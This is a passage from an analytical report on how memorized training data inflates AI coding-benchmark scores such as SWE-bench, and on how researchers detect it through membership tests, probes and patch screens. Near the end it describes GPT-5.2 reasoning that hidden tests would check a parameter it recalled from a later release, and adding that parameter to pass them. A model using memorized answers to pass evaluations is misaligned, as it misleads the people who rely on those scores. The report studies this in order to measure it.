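The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exposed task than to a randomly chosen unexposed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On SWE-bench Verified with StarCoder2, the AUC was 0.47 for loss, 0.49 for zlib and 0.45 for the reference method. Min-K% was also close to chance.

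Some of the same methods did much better when they only had to determine whether a whole project was in the training data. The reference method then scored 0.96 and Min-K% scored 0.81. Fixes are harder to detect because they change so little code. In astropy-12907, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the gold patch replaces the number 1 with the variable `right` on one line, and the probability scores are almost the same before and after the change.

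Chopra's measurements suggest this is a general problem. In a typical mature project, only 1.9% of the text in the files that a commit changes is new. A model trained on a file from before the fix has therefore trained on nearly all the text in the fixed version, so assigning that text high probabilities doesn't show which version was in its training data.

These methods also need access that companies often don't give. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) notes that membership tests typically use token probabilities, and that most were designed for ordinary text rather than code. The closed models on the SWE-bench leaderboard return text without these probabilities. An earlier test for code, TraWiC, detected 83.87% of the code used to train a model, compared with 47.64% for a standard tool that looks for copied code, according to *Trained Without My Consent* (2024). Even when a test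 reliably shows that a model trained on a file, it doesn't show whether the file already contained the fix.

### How BenchChecker looks for a project

BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues' method, infers exposure without prompting the model about the fix. It first tests whether the model was trained on the project, using only the text of the model's answers. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's public history just before the training cutoff. If both are true, it counts the task as exposed.

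To test for the project in the training data, the software takes pieces of the project's code, cuts each one off just before a chosen word and has the model continue it several times. A piece counts as a hit if any continuation gives exactly the right word. For example, if the names `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` often occur together in a project, a piece can contain the first name and end just before the second.

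A model could often guess the next word without having seen the project, so the researchers choose what they call signature snippets, which meet three conditions:

- The pattern occurs more than once in the project, because models memorize repeated text more readily. It can be a copied block of code, a repeated comment or licence notice, or a group of words that tend to occur together.
- The missing word is rare in other projects. The software checks this against word counts from a large collection of public code.
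- The text before the gap gives little help in guessing the word. The software measures this with a small model, which is less likely to have memorized the project. It ignores any part of the word that already appears in the query, since that part would be easy to guess.

All three conditions were necessary. Without the repetition requirement, the test found only 43% of the projects in the training data. Without the rare words, it wrongly flagged 49% of the projects outside it, and without the context check it wrongly flagged 32%.

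The number of hits then has to be compared with what guessing would produce. Let *P₀* be the chance of a hit on a project the model has never seen. The probability of at least *k* hits in *n* queries by chance is:

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P₀*^*i* × (1 − *P₀*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* queries are hits. In an invented example, 9 of 40 queries are hits and the chance rate is 0.08, the value that worked best for Python. Guessing would produce 3.2 hits on average, and the probability of 9 or more is about 0.004, so 9 hits would be strong evidence that the model trained on the project or on code copied from it.

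The result depends heavily on the chance rate. For Java, whose code is more predictable, the best value was about 0.2. At that rate, guessing would produce 8 hits on average, and the same 9 hits would give *p* = 0.41, which is no evidence of exposure. For the leaderboard study, Wu and colleagues therefore estimated the chance rate separately for each model, using projects created after that model's training cutoff.

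The formula also assumes the queries are independent. Eight hits in 40 independent queries would give *p* = 0.013. But if the 40 queries were 20 pairs of near copies, the evidence would amount to 4 hits in 20, and *p* would be 0.07. The software removes similar queries to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to hits on rare, hard-to-guess words, so its final value is a score for the strength of the evidence, not an exact probability.

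### How BenchChecker looks for the fix

Software searches for the fix without involving the model. It takes the last public version of the project before the model's training cutoff, because companies usually collect recent code. It removes comments from the gold patch, standardises the formatting and finds the corresponding function in that version. It then compares the patch's lines with the function's, using a separate model that measures how similar two pieces of code are in meaning. If every part of the patch has a close match, the software counts the fix as present.

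Developers may have rewritten the code so much that the lines no longer match, even though the program still behaves correctly. In doubtful cases, the software puts the later code into the old snapshot and runs the task's hidden tests. If they all pass, it also counts the fix as present. This check can fail when the later code depends on variables or functions that the snapshot lacks.

In a task from the Java library Jackson, for instance, the fix added a check that blocks dangerous types of data. The developers later moved the check into a separate class and left only a short call to it in the original file. The similarity search found the call but missed the check.

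### Validation

Wu and colleagues validated the method on three open models whose training data they could examine. The complete method had an AUC of 0.945 with StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, where it found 97.9% of the exposed tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It was less accurate on two Java benchmarks, with AUCs of about 0.84 and 0.85, mainly because outdated copies are more common in Java.

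These results are good, but the validation has problems. Wu and colleagues say that StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2 were all trained on The Stack v2. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, four months before the date of the archive from which Lozhkov and colleagues built that dataset. The labels for these two models are therefore based on a dataset that didn't exist when the models were released. Many of the labels are probably still right, since most of the fixes are older than 2023, but the results for StarCoder2 are better evidence.

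The project-level test also used an easy comparison. All 12 SWE-bench projects were in the training data, so the researchers added 100 Python projects created after September 2023 as examples of absent ones. BenchChecker separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the 12 are old and famous, and people widely discuss and copy their code. It would be harder to tell whether a model had trained on such a project or had only seen pieces of it elsewhere.

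Copied code causes false alarms. In a separate study, Wu and colleagues tested three models on 580 projects created after the models' reported training cutoffs. Between 12% and 14% of the projects tested positive at *p* < 0.05, though chance should account for at most 5%. One of these collects several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. A recent creation date therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is new.

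### Leaderboard scores without the exposed tasks

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to submissions on two public leaderboards. Every closed model they analysed tested positive for every project in both benchmarks. The labels of individual tasks therefore came entirely from the search for the fix and depended on the training cutoff. Where a company hadn't published a cutoff, the researchers assumed it was three months before the model's release.

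For each of the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, either 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks counted as unexposed. The submissions scored 5% to 12% lower on these tasks, in relative terms, than on the full benchmark. The leading submission, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model, scored 78.8% on the full benchmark and 74.7% on the unexposed tasks.

The falls were larger on the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, ranging from 10% to 55.9%. Llama 4 had the largest fall, resolving 20 of the 128 tasks but only 4 of the 58 unexposed ones. With numbers this small, the fall would have been 34% instead of 56% if two more of the 20 resolved tasks had been unexposed.

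These figures are consistent with contamination raising scores but don't establish it, because a model may not remember a fix that was in its training data. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all top ten submissions failed even though the fixes were in the training data. In 16, the models had changed the wrong part of the code. In django-14792, for example, the gold patch changes one line in a function that returns a time zone's name, but the leading submission edited a different function in the database code.

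All ten submissions also resolved 61 tasks whose fixes BenchChecker had not found. More than half of these tasks' descriptions included a specific case that triggers the bug, and about a third hinted at the solution, so the models could have worked out the fixes from the descriptions.

### Why the unexposed tasks are harder

A lower score on the unexposed tasks is evidence of contamination only if those tasks are otherwise as easy as the rest. They aren't a random sample, because BenchChecker labels a task as unexposed mainly when developers have since removed or rewritten the fix. Code that developers keep rewriting may be more complicated, which would make the tasks harder.

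The estimated completion times show a clear difference. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of SWE-bench Verified (42 of 500) but 14% of the larger unexposed set (25 of 174). Scores would therefore fall even if the models had memorized nothing. To remove this effect, the score in each time band can be weighted by the band's share of the full benchmark. The counts that Wu and colleagues published give these results:

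| Submission | All 500 tasks | Unexposed tasks | Unexposed tasks, reweighted by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| EPAM with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The mix of completion times explains between 37% and 70% of the fall for these four submissions, leaving about 1 to 5 percentage points unexplained. The rest could come from contamination, but it could also come from differences in difficulty between tasks in the same time band, because the four bands are broad.

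Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where the resolution rates of all top ten submissions were at least 20% lower, in relative terms, on the 25 unexposed tasks than on all 42 tasks in the band. They suggest that models rely more on memory when a bug is harder. But the leading submission resolved 10 of the 17 exposed tasks (59%) and 9 of the 25 unexposed ones (36%), and this difference of 23 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error of about 30. The other nine submissions add little independent evidence, because they attempted the same tasks and most of them used models from the same Claude 4 family.

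### Whether newer models depend less on exposure

On SWE-bench Verified, the relative fall in score when exposed tasks are excluded shrinks from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in May 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. However, the same gap in percentage points is a smaller relative fall when the overall score is higher, and the trend is much less clear in percentage points. GPT-4 scored 22.4% on all tasks and 12.9% on the unexposed ones, a gap of 9.5 points. The gap was 6.4 points for Claude 3, 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.4 for GPT-5.

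Some tasks that count as unexposed may also have been in the training data. For Claude 3, 128 tasks counted as unexposed, compared with 174 for several models with later cutoffs. At least 46 fixes must therefore have been in the code at the earlier date but removed, or changed beyond recognition, by the later one. A company that trains on older code as well as the latest version could easily have included them. Counting such tasks as unexposed would make the gap between exposed and unexposed tasks look smaller than it is, especially for newer models.

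BenchChecker also can't detect exposure through issues, discussions or release notes, because these contain no code to compare with the patch. For models trained on full project histories, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every task from a project that tests positive. This would leave no SWE-bench Verified tasks for any of the closed models they analysed.

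## Asking the model what it remembers

BenchChecker can show that a fix was probably in a model's training data, but not whether the model remembers it. Several research teams have tested memory more directly by withholding something a programmer would need for the task, such as the project's code, and checking whether the model supplies it anyway. These tests, called probes, work with closed models because they need only the models' answers.

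A model may name the right file because it memorized the fix, or because it learned enough about the project in training to guess. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove memorization, so a probe needs comparison tasks from projects the model saw in training, but with fixes it couldn't have seen.

### Naming the file without seeing the project

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2024 and May 2025. Each model received the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and had to name the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

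The researchers ran the same probe on several other sets of tasks. One was a random sample of SWE-bench tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. Another came from the same 12 projects but consisted mostly of issues opened after SWE-bench's builders had collected their data. A third came from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The averages below give all ten models equal weight:

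| Tasks | Average of ten models | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 67.0% | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 63.5% | 69% |
| Newer issues, same projects (217) | 50.0% | 59% |
| Other popular projects (245) | 50.4% | 55% |

The best result on other popular projects is 53% in the paper's summary but 56% in its chart, for Claude Opus 4. With either figure, the models did much better on SWE-bench tasks than on tasks from the other projects.

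Some issues contain hints to the answer. For example, one scikit-learn issue includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which names the folder to look in. About a quarter of the issues in each set mention a file path or an import like this. Excluding these issues lowers the average to 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 39.0% on newer issues and 37.4% on other projects, so the hints don't explain the gap between the sets.

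Liang and colleagues also treat the difference in scores between SWE-bench Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks as a sign of memorization, since teams use the Verified tasks far more often. This evidence is weak. The difference for o3 is 7 points, about the margin of error for samples of this size, and one version of GPT-4o did better on the other tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had also selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to find.

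Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar probe on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two monthly sets from SWE-rebench and with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports. The BeetleBox issues came from five Python projects, and one of the researchers had replaced any that were too vague to act on. The models saw either the issue alone or the issue with a list of the project's files. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

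| Tasks | Named every edited file (issue only) | Named at least one (issue only) | Named at least one (with file list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues say the models did almost six times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, and about three times as well as on SWE-rebench. But the two models' percentages in the first column give a ratio of about 5.3 for BeetleBox, and between 3.3 and 7.9 for SWE-rebench.

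These ratios probably exaggerate the role of memory, because naming every file is harder when a fix edits more of them. Gold patches in SWE-bench Verified edit only 1.3 files on average. A model with a 70% chance of naming any given file would identify all the files in a three-file fix 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a one-file fix. When naming one correct file counts as success, the ratios fall to between 1.6 and 2.4.

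In the last column, where the models had a list of files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both. On the January tasks, the models could usually work out where a bug was if they knew what files existed, so much of their advantage on SWE-bench Verified may have come from already knowing the file names. Even with the list, they did worse on BeetleBox and the September tasks than on SWE-bench Verified.

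### Rewriting a deleted function

A file path is short and often easy to guess, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce code. They deleted every function that the gold patch changes and gave the model the functions' names, the rest of the file and the issue. The model had one attempt to write the missing functions, without access to any other file.

They then counted how many sequences of five consecutive tokens in the model's answer also occur in the developers' fixed version. An answer of 104 tokens contains 100 such sequences, so an overlap of 35% means 35 of them match. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects.

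The other models varied widely. GPT-4.1 had an overlap of 8.3% on SWE-bench Verified, less than its 11.5% on a private set of C# tasks. o3-mini named the right file for 68% of the Verified tasks but had an overlap of 3.6%, so a model can do well on one probe and score very low on another.

High overlap with the fixed function could also come from a model remembering the old, faulty one, since most fixes change only a few lines. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing each answer with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version. The answers from OpenAI's models usually were too, but by less than two percentage points. On newer issues, six of the eight models gave answers closer to the faulty version.

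This comparison is a better test of whether a model remembers the fix. The models had read the issue, so they might have written something close to the fixed version by solving the problem. If so, their answers should also have leaned toward the fixed version on newer issues, and most did not. The differences are only a few points, which is too small to show how many individual fixes a model remembers.

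A third probe gave the models only the lines of code just before each changed passage, without the issue, and had them continue from there. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. These figures are harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues published no results for other tasks. About a third of SWE-bench Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines, and a good programmer could sometimes predict a line from the code above it.

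### Questioning that adapts to the answers

A fixed prompt can fail to elicit something that a different prompt would. For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could change its instructions and questions, and write the first words of the other model's reply.

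After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could use earlier replies to adjust its approach. Because GPT-5 had the answers, its questions might have revealed them, so a second judge checked every case rated "strong" for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

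The clearest of these examples is django-11099. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so it accepted usernames ending in a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier and a request for the exact text and patch. It named the right file and wrote both changed lines correctly, with the right line numbers. The identifier contains only the project's name and a number, so the model couldn't have worked out the patch from the question.

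The other two published examples are less convincing. For django-11451, GPT-5.2 received part of the issue's title, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model wrote the developers' check for a missing username or password word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the check too early. The function can also receive the username under another name, and the model's version would return before looking for it. A model can therefore remember the text of a fix and still write a faulty patch.

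For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before it. The question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The answer shows that the model remembered an earlier version of the file, but it could have answered this way without seeing the fix.

OpenAI concludes that all three models were trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions. Its report doesn't give the number of tasks in each category, so readers can't tell how common strong contamination is. It also doesn't include results from the same questioning on tasks too new to be in the models' training data.

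The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests less memorization, but SWE-Bench Pro patches also change 107 lines on average, and a model is much less likely to reproduce all of those than the two lines of django-11099. A fairer comparison would use patches of similar length from both benchmarks, or count how many distinctive details the model recalls.

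Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used people as both questioners and judges. Experts divided each SWE-bench Verified description into pieces, ordered from general to specific. They first gave the model the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, and then revealed more in each round. After each answer, they looked for correct details that they hadn't yet disclosed. They sorted the results into four levels:

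- no valid recall;
- recall of the files or names that the fix affects;
- recall of the logic of the repair;
- recall of actual lines from the patch or details of the tests.

For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage by this standard, and more than 18% reached the highest level. The 65% figure probably overstates how many fixes the models memorized, because it includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Each new piece of the description also makes a correct guess easier.

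Chen and colleagues report no comparison with unseen tasks for this experiment, although they had suitable ones. To test how disguising a repository affects scores, they used 110 SWE-rebench tasks, all newer than one of their models. If experts had also found "leakage" in, say, 40% of those tasks, good guessing would explain most of the 65%. The 18% is stronger evidence because exact lines and test details are harder to guess, but very short patches could still account for some of it.

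### Screening finished patches

Developers can also look for signs of memorization in the patches that a model submits during a normal evaluation. This requires no special questions and examines the attempts that determine the score.

Anthropic describes a screen for memorized solutions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the solution was memorized. It looks for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where the programmer had other options. It is instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program flags patches that copy many of the developers' comments.

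Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two earlier models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with nine programming languages. If any attempt by any model looked memorized, Anthropic excluded the task for all three models. Because no cut-off is obviously correct, Anthropic recalculated the scores at every cut-off. Its reference cut-off of 0.7 excluded 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark.

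At that value, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so most of each lead remained. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

However, as Anthropic put flagged tasks back in, the earlier models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview may have memorized the fixes for some hard tasks that the earlier models couldn't solve. A lead that remains after screening also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because memorization that the screen misses may raise all the models' scores.

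The screen is likely to miss cases where a model remembers how the developers solved a problem but writes the code differently. It is also likely to miss cases where the fix is so short that any good solution would look the same, because the auditor has to disregard the similarity even if the model remembered the fix. Recall of a fix like the one for django-11099 would be very hard to detect this way.

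Anthropic also screened the results of its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, for signs of memorization. According to the footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without the flagged tasks. The blog post objects that Anthropic still reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without saying which tasks it had flagged. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, say that Anthropic left those tasks out of its headline scores. The footnote's wording fits the blog post's account better, since it mentions the exclusion only in connection with the lead. A published list of flagged tasks would settle the matter and let other developers apply the same exclusions.

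Raghavendra and colleagues used a simpler screen for *SWE Atlas*. They compared the lines added in each passing patch with those added in the reference solution. Their main measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of added lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either. They set no cut-off, but reasoned that memorized solutions would cluster near 1, the score for identical patches.

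| Passing patches | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Writing tests, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Writing tests, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 |

The refactoring results imply that the models share more of their added lines with the reference than the third to a half given in the paper. If two patches each add 100 lines and share 68, they contain 132 different lines between them, so their similarity is 68/132, or 0.52. An average of 0.51 therefore corresponds to about two-thirds of the lines in patches of equal length. Much of this overlap may not come from memorization, because refactoring often means moving existing code, and two programmers who move the same function will add the same lines.

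Averages can also hide the cluster of copied patches that the screen is meant to find. If a fifth of the patches were exact copies and the rest had an average similarity of 0.39, the overall average would still be 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues say the distribution they observed doesn't fit word-for-word memorization, but they published only the averages. They also acknowledge that the check can't rule out contamination.

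### How memory gets past a faulty test

Memory has its largest effect on tasks whose tests demand something the description doesn't state, such as the parameter `edit_only` in django-14725.

OpenAI published part of GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task. The model recalled the parameter, then inferred that the snapshot, which came from the development of Django 4.1, might predate it. It decided to add the parameter itself and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had used information about a later release to predict what the tests would require.

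A screen that compares patches could easily miss this, because a single parameter name is a very small similarity. OpenAI could see what had happened because it could read the model's reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't do with closed models.

Memorization can also cause audits to miss faulty tasks. An audit that selects tasks that a model failed, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, will skip a faulty task if the model passes the unfair test by remembering what it requires.

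Faulty tasks can help test whether a model remembers a fix. A model that hasn't seen the fix should rarely pass a test that requires a name missing from the task description, so frequent passes suggest that it has. Suppose a benchmark has 40 such tasks. A model passes 80% of the time if it remembers the fix, and guesses the name 5% of the time if it doesn't. A model that remembered none of the fixes would pass about 2 tasks. A model that passed 12 would probably remember the fixes for about a third of the 40 tasks.

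The calculation depends on the rate of lucky guesses, which may be well above 5% for strong models. Projects often name things consistently, and a model that has read the surrounding code can imitate the pattern. Benchmark builders could measure the rate on new tasks with equally strict tests. They could also keep the unfair tasks they discard and run them separately from the benchmark for this purpose.

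When a builder repairs such a task by stating the required name in the description, every model gets information that only a model exposed to the fix had before. This makes the test fairer and removes part of the advantage of having seen the fix. It doesn't help if the model also remembers the rest of the fix.

### Knowing a library and knowing a fix

The main objection to these probes is that a good programmer is supposed to know popular libraries. Someone who has worked on Django for years could read the issue in django-11451 and name the file without looking at the code. A model with the same knowledge will be more useful for real work on Django. But remembering the fix for a 2019 bug helps with almost nothing except the benchmark, because developers won't need that fix again.

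Prathifkumar and colleagues reply that knowledge of popular libraries should carry over to other popular projects, and they found no such carryover. But some popular projects are better known than others. Django has been public since 2005, while LangChain, one of the five BeetleBox projects, dates from 2022. A model's training data may include far more about Django and its files than about LangChain.

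Newer issues from the same projects provide a better control, because the library stays the same and only the fix is new. In the study by Liang and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 67.0% on SWE-bench Verified to 50.0% on these newer issues, no better than on unrelated projects. If the models' advantage on SWE-bench Verified came only from general knowledge of its 12 projects, they should have kept some of it on the newer issues.

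The clearer descriptions in SWE-bench Verified can't explain much of this fall, since the models averaged 63.5% on SWE-bench tasks outside it. Developers may have added or moved files after the models were trained, so that what the models had learned about a project was out of date. The fall could also come from the newer set having fewer tasks from Django, which supplies more than a third of SWE-bench Verified and whose files may be easier to guess than those of other projects. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues chose the newer issues by SWE-bench's collection date, so some may have been in the latest models' training data, which would make the fall look too small.

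A stricter version of this control would use only new issues in files that existed under the same name before the training cutoff. It would also match the old and new tasks by project, description length and number of edited files. If a model still did much better on the old tasks, familiarity with the library would be an unlikely explanation.

Another control is to check which details the model recalls. Details that appear only in the fixed version are better evidence than anything already in the snapshot, so the django-11099 example is stronger than the astropy-13236 one. Among those details, arbitrary choices are better evidence than necessary ones. Any competent fix for django-11451 has to check for a missing username, but the wording of a comment or the name of a new helper function could easily differ. Anthropic's auditor uses the same principle.

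A model may use both kinds of knowledge on the same task. Its general knowledge of Django may lead it to the right file, where it recalls the fix from the surrounding code. No probe can neatly separate how much each kind contributed to its success on a single task. The controls are more useful for estimating how much better a model does, across many tasks, when it could have seen the fixes.

### When a probe finds nothing

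A model may remember a fix even if a probe fails to elicit it. The answer can depend on how the question is worded, which is why OpenAI allowed GPT-5 many attempts. A company could also train its model not to repeat text from its training data, but the model might still use that text when it writes code.

A model may recall some details only while it is working on the task. GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` after seeing the state of the repository. Anthropic describes another case in which Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the developers' version. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. A short quiz about the task, without the code, might not have revealed this.

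To interpret a negative result, a tester needs to know how often the probe succeeds when the model has memorized the fix. The tester can estimate this by training a small open model on a known set of fixes, repeating some of them until the model can reproduce them, and then running the probe on it. If the probe recovers only 20% of the memorized fixes, finding 5 in a benchmark of 500 tasks would suggest that the tested model has memorized about 25. The rate may be different for a large closed model, but without such a measurement the 5 are only a minimum.

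## Comparing scores on new, private and altered tasks

A model may have memorised a fix and still be able to solve the task without it, so the number of fixes it can reproduce doesn't show how much memorisation has raised its score. To estimate that, researchers compare its benchmark score with its score on similar tasks where memorised fixes shouldn't help. These can be issues newer than the model, tasks from code that was never public, or old tasks disguised so that the model can't match them to the originals. If exposure to the fixes has raised the benchmark score, the model should do worse on these tasks.

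The hard part is making the tasks similar. The gap between two scores has two components:

gap = effect of exposure + effect of every other difference between the tasks

Differences between benchmarks other than contamination can have a large effect on scores. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored about twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original SWE-bench. The fixes in both sets are old and public, so the gap comes mainly from the human screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. A model that had memorized nothing could therefore score half as high on a new, unscreened benchmark as on SWE-bench Verified.

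### Collecting new tasks

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live both collect new tasks automatically. For each SWE-rebench task, Badertdinov and colleagues record when the issue and the pull request appeared, and compare these dates with each model's release date. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes any task that predates the model's release.

This rule is cautious, because companies stop collecting training data some time before they release a model. It also leaves a new model with no clean tasks on its release day. For example, the leaderboard's version of GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, so all its results on February's tasks count as possibly contaminated, even though its training data probably ended earlier.

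Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves, five times, with the same prompts and the same simple scaffold, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from a better scaffold.

For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues began with 2,609 popular Python projects and kept only issues opened since January 2024. An AI agent prepares the environment for each project snapshot by reading the set-up files, choosing a base system, installing the project and trying to run its tests. Another agent checks the result and sends failures back. They planned to add tasks every month with almost no manual work.

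Both benchmarks then run the hidden tests with and without the gold patch, but nobody reads each task to check whether its tests are fair. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model in place of human reviewers, training it on the labels OpenAI's reviewers gave to SWE-bench tasks. On 413 examples held out of training, its labels were correct 79% of the time for the clarity of the issue and 67% of the time for the fairness of the tests.

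These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Of the 413 issues, 329 had the same clarity label, so a program that gave every issue that label would have been right 80% of the time. Always giving the most common label for the tests would have been right 56% of the time. SWE-rebench publishes its automatic labels with each task, but they are a poor replacement for human screening.

### The first comparisons with SWE-bench Verified

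In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues ran several open models on both SWE-bench Verified and new tasks from March and April of that year:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

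Every model did worse on the new tasks, but the lack of screening could explain that. Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is more informative, because each set of tasks is equally hard for both. The later version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 0.6 on the new tasks, which is consistent with the gain coming from exposure or tuning rather than skill. However, it also gained 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, so the evidence is weak.

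Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the OpenHands scaffold with identical settings, resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. They suspected that models and scaffolds were overfitted to SWE-bench, so they divided the SWE-bench-Live tasks by project. The model resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects.

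They took this as support for their suspicion, but the 4-point difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 6 points. Most of the gap, about 20 points, is between SWE-bench Verified and the new tasks from the old projects. Even these two sets have different mixes of projects. Of the 216 new tasks, 210 come from Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray, and none come from Django, the largest source of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

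The new fixes are also much larger. A gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files on average, compared with about 17 lines in 1.3 files in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the new tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changes more than 100 lines or at least three files. Patch size could therefore account for much of the gap in scores.

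SWE-bench-Live also allows a fairer comparison, between its own older and newer tasks. The issues date from January 2024 to April 2025, and Prathifkumar and colleagues give November 2024 as the training cutoff of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model could have seen the fixes for many of the earlier issues but not for the latest ones. If exposure had helped much, the model's score should have fallen on the 2025 issues. Zhang and colleagues found only small changes from quarter to quarter, with a slight dip at the end of 2024 and a recovery in early 2025.

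This suggests that exposure to a recent fix helped the model little. The result may not apply to SWE-bench, whose fixes are years older and so have had much more time to spread through later versions, copies and discussions.

### Recent results and changing difficulty

The February 2026 set on the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard contains 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 80.9%, though with a different scaffold.

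The leaderboard gives the 65.3% score a standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only the variation between five runs on the same 57 tasks. If the month had produced 57 different tasks of the same kind, the score could have been 12 points higher or lower. This uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing scores on the new tasks with scores on SWE-bench Verified, but less when comparing two models on the same tasks.

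Difficulty also changes from month to month. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.9 points ahead of it in January and 1.1 points behind in February. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February.

Rule changes may explain some of these changes in scores. In February, the maintainers removed the example solutions from the prompt and dropped the 80-step limit. For some tasks, they also added the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call. This makes the tests fairer, but scores from before and after February are no longer comparable. One model's score rose 20 points in a single month, which is more than most of the gaps researchers have attributed to contamination.

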